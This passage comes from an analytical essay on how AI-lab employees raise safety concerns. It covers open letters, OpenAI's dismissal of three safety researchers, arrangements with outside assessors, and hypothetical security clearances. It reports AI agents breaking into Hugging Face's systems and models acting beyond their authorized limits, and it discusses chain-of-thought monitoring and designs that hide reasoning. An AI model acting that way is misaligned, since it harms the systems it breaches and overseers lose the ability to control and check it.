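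Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both endorsed the letter's main idea in September, calling for a slower pace. This is evidence against a pessimistic reading of the theory, in which companies ignore staff who don't threaten to leave. But the endorsements came about six weeks after the letter, and other events may have influenced them. In late August an outside investigation showed how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Coxon was shaken by its findings and resigned days later, and his warning spread widely. His exit seems to have encouraged others to speak, as departures did in East Germany, because he said why he was leaving and colleagues confirmed part of what he said.

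A company also gives up little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, since a general rule would bind its competitors too. It gives up more by holding back its own models. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. These decisions are evidence against the view that commercial pressure always prevails. Still, OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on August 28, and the pauses followed damaging incidents that would have worried managers even if no employee had signed anything.

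The journalist and podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks companies listen to staff partly because they fear they won't be able to keep and hire the people they need. If he is right, even a letter with no explicit threat puts some pressure on managers, because they can imagine the signers leaving. Wiblin wants more employees to object, but he doesn't measure how often objecting works. His argument implies that large groups should win more than lone objectors who make comparable demands, and a record of what companies conceded to each would test this.

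### Speaking while staying

In the game, a director gives way to a physicist only if he would rather lose the disputed benefit than lose the physicist. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, so those who stay should be able to say more than easily replaced staff can before managers punish them.

Hubinger and Marks fit this prediction, since both run research teams and wrote under their own names. Balesni and Korbak were just as frank at OpenAI. Balesni wrote publicly that he worked there and thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed both of them, along with Wang, within weeks.

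### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three had helped to write a 2025 paper about chain of thought, the working notes that some AI models produce before they answer. These notes can reveal that a model is planning something its developers would not want, and the paper urged companies to preserve this way of monitoring models. Their work on this subject brought them into contact with outsiders, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times.

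In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says that he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the version he shared.

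Korbak had a different reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation. He wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app. He had also argued inside OpenAI that METR might not get enough access, while a vice president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

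On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. On October 1 the company called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

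OpenAI said its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. A research executive had already told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

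The researchers replied on October 8 in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of the leak and said the article had undermined their work on an agreement between companies. They also wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the METR investigation while Korbak was working on it. Each of them said they had heard a different reason for the dismissal.

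| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | It did not link the dismissals to METR |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared company secrets | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had old access from a recruiting task, opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

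OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate, because a competitor could profit from knowing how its models work. Disappearing messages also make it impossible to check what someone shared. Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which can also be true. The investigators questioned other employees too, which suggests that they did not start with only these three names. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters.

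The three researchers had pressed OpenAI on the same issues that brought them under suspicion, and they say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI has not published evidence for its claims. Balesni first wrote that they had lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. He later said that part of him hoped it was just "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Balesni was one of those dismissed and is unsure of the motive, so outsiders have even less reason to be certain.

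The effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang's view that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If her former colleagues agree, they will be more careful even if OpenAI had good grounds. Thezvi noticed that current OpenAI employees had not commented on the dismissals. In November 2023 nearly all the staff defended Altman, but he was the chief executive and the board's reasons concerned only him. In 2026 any employee who defended the three researchers would have been criticizing the managers who had just dismissed them.

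Earlier dismissals at OpenAI left similar disputes. The company dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, for alleged sexual discrimination. She denies the allegation. These cases do not prove retaliation, since people who object can also break rules, but they show how hard it is for outsiders to tell why someone was dismissed.

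The cases support only a narrow version of the prediction, that researchers who are hard to replace can publish alarming opinions about their employer and keep their jobs. They seem to have much less protection when a dispute involves technical secrets, which may be worth more to the company than any one researcher. If OpenAI or Anthropic openly dismissed a senior researcher for an opinion, even the narrow version would be in doubt.

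### Congress and the earlier warnings

On October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and set a deadline of November 13 for answers to 11 sets of questions. As members of the House minority, they cannot compel OpenAI to reply. Casar had asked the company about its security incidents in August and found its answer "insufficient", according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026).

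The legislators also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin notes that OpenAI later tested its new monitoring tools on a replay of the breach, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The employees had apparently identified a weakness that the company could reduce once it made this a priority.

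Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some employees had already warned OpenAI's leaders and directors that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain its technology fairly easily, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Employees also changed the sandboxes, the closed environments for testing new models, without always checking the changes for security problems. In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote a memo on the risk of Chinese infiltration and shared it with some directors after an outsider broke into the company's messaging system.

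Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The account comes from five unnamed people, and OpenAI disputes that it neglected the problem. It says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and keeps its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access rules. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

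These were technical objections, which program leaders should want to hear. But fixing the faults would have delayed new products, and nobody could be sure an attack would come. Managers at Thiokol had weighed the warnings about the O-rings in much the same way. OpenAI's employees were also free to leave for a competitor, but this evidently did not make their warnings more persuasive.

### Contact with outsiders

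Stricter secrecy would probably reduce employees' conversations with outsiders before it reduced conversations among colleagues. Colleagues have to talk to do their work, and managers would have trouble punishing all such talk. Conversations with outside researchers are less necessary and may break confidentiality rules. This matters because outside assessors may depend on staff to tell them where to look.

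Korbak said after the dismissals that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The dismissals may therefore have discouraged employees from speaking up inside the company as well as outside it. His evidence is secondhand, and he has a personal interest in the dispute. But a person who has just seen a colleague lose his job after messaging a researcher would plausibly stop sending such messages.

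OpenAI has meanwhile expanded its formal contact with outsiders. On September 12, Altman promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. On November 16, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI systems behave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access", including source code, unreleased models and discussions with researchers. No law required OpenAI to grant this access, although it had promised independent assessments in a voluntary accord with the White House.

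Under the agreements, Apollo's assessors can still speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others who approach them. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, as saying that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standard yet exists for such work, that assessors can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

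Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The arrangement lasts only four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. An employee who wants to warn an assessor must either be on the approved list or let the company know about the conversation, which would discourage the employees whose warnings are most critical of management.

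In October Anthropic announced that METR's staff would get employee-like access to its offices and internal systems, and it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. Anthropic's employees may therefore talk unless the subject is forbidden, whereas OpenAI's usually need approval first. Comparing the two companies could be useful if METR recorded how many employees at each approached it.

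The record so far supports a more specific prediction, that informal contact becomes riskier while official contact may expand. Counting conversations with outside researchers before and after October 1 would help test this. The prediction would be wrong if staff kept talking freely to outsiders but stopped arguing with each other.

### What the public record leaves out

Nobody outside the companies knows how many employees have left over safety, so public resignations may make speaking out seem more or less common among those who leave than it is. Suppose 30 people resign publicly over safety. If 10 others leave quietly for the same reason, 75 percent of those who left over safety have spoken out, but if 570 others do, only 5 percent have. Newspapers would carry the same 30 names in both cases. They would also be more likely to report a dramatic warning from an employee of a well-known company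 than a resignation after a polite argument.

There are also no totals for the staff who stay. Wang guessed that the 1,386 signers she counted on the July letter made up 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier developers, which would put the total at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, feared the consequences or never heard of it. The signers may also have wanted different things, since someone can support government action to slow the whole industry and still approve of what her own employer is doing.

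Better figures would separate safety staff from others and count those who joined as well as those who left. Anonymous surveys could then measure how many people in each group had held back an objection. Companies could collect much of this themselves, but outsiders would have reason to distrust the results if employees thought managers could trace answers back to them.

### If AI staff needed clearances

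Requiring employees to hold a government clearance would change several of these predictions, especially if one clearance decision applied at every developer. Anyone who lost a clearance would then be unable to work for a competitor, so fewer critics would probably leave, and more of those who stayed would probably keep quiet.

If frontier AI work were classified, critics who left publicly could still write essays like Robinson's about a company's culture, because opinions are not classified. They would have more trouble giving examples, and officials might insist on reading the text first. A letter like *Pacing the Frontier* would be harder to organize, since employees of different companies would have to be careful discussing the facts that worried them. Assessors without clearances would lose access to the most sensitive systems, even if staff were willing to talk.

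None of this would silence everyone. Scientists at Chicago signed Szilard's petition under much stricter rules, and Schoppa's argument implies that people who cannot leave may become more willing to organize. Some researchers would refuse to apply for a clearance, and foreign employees might lose their jobs without objecting to anything. If the government required clearances for only some teams, scholars could compare how often cleared and uncleared employees of the same company left, signed letters or approached outside assessors. They would have to start before the rule took effect, because the people who accepted a clearance might already have been less inclined to object.
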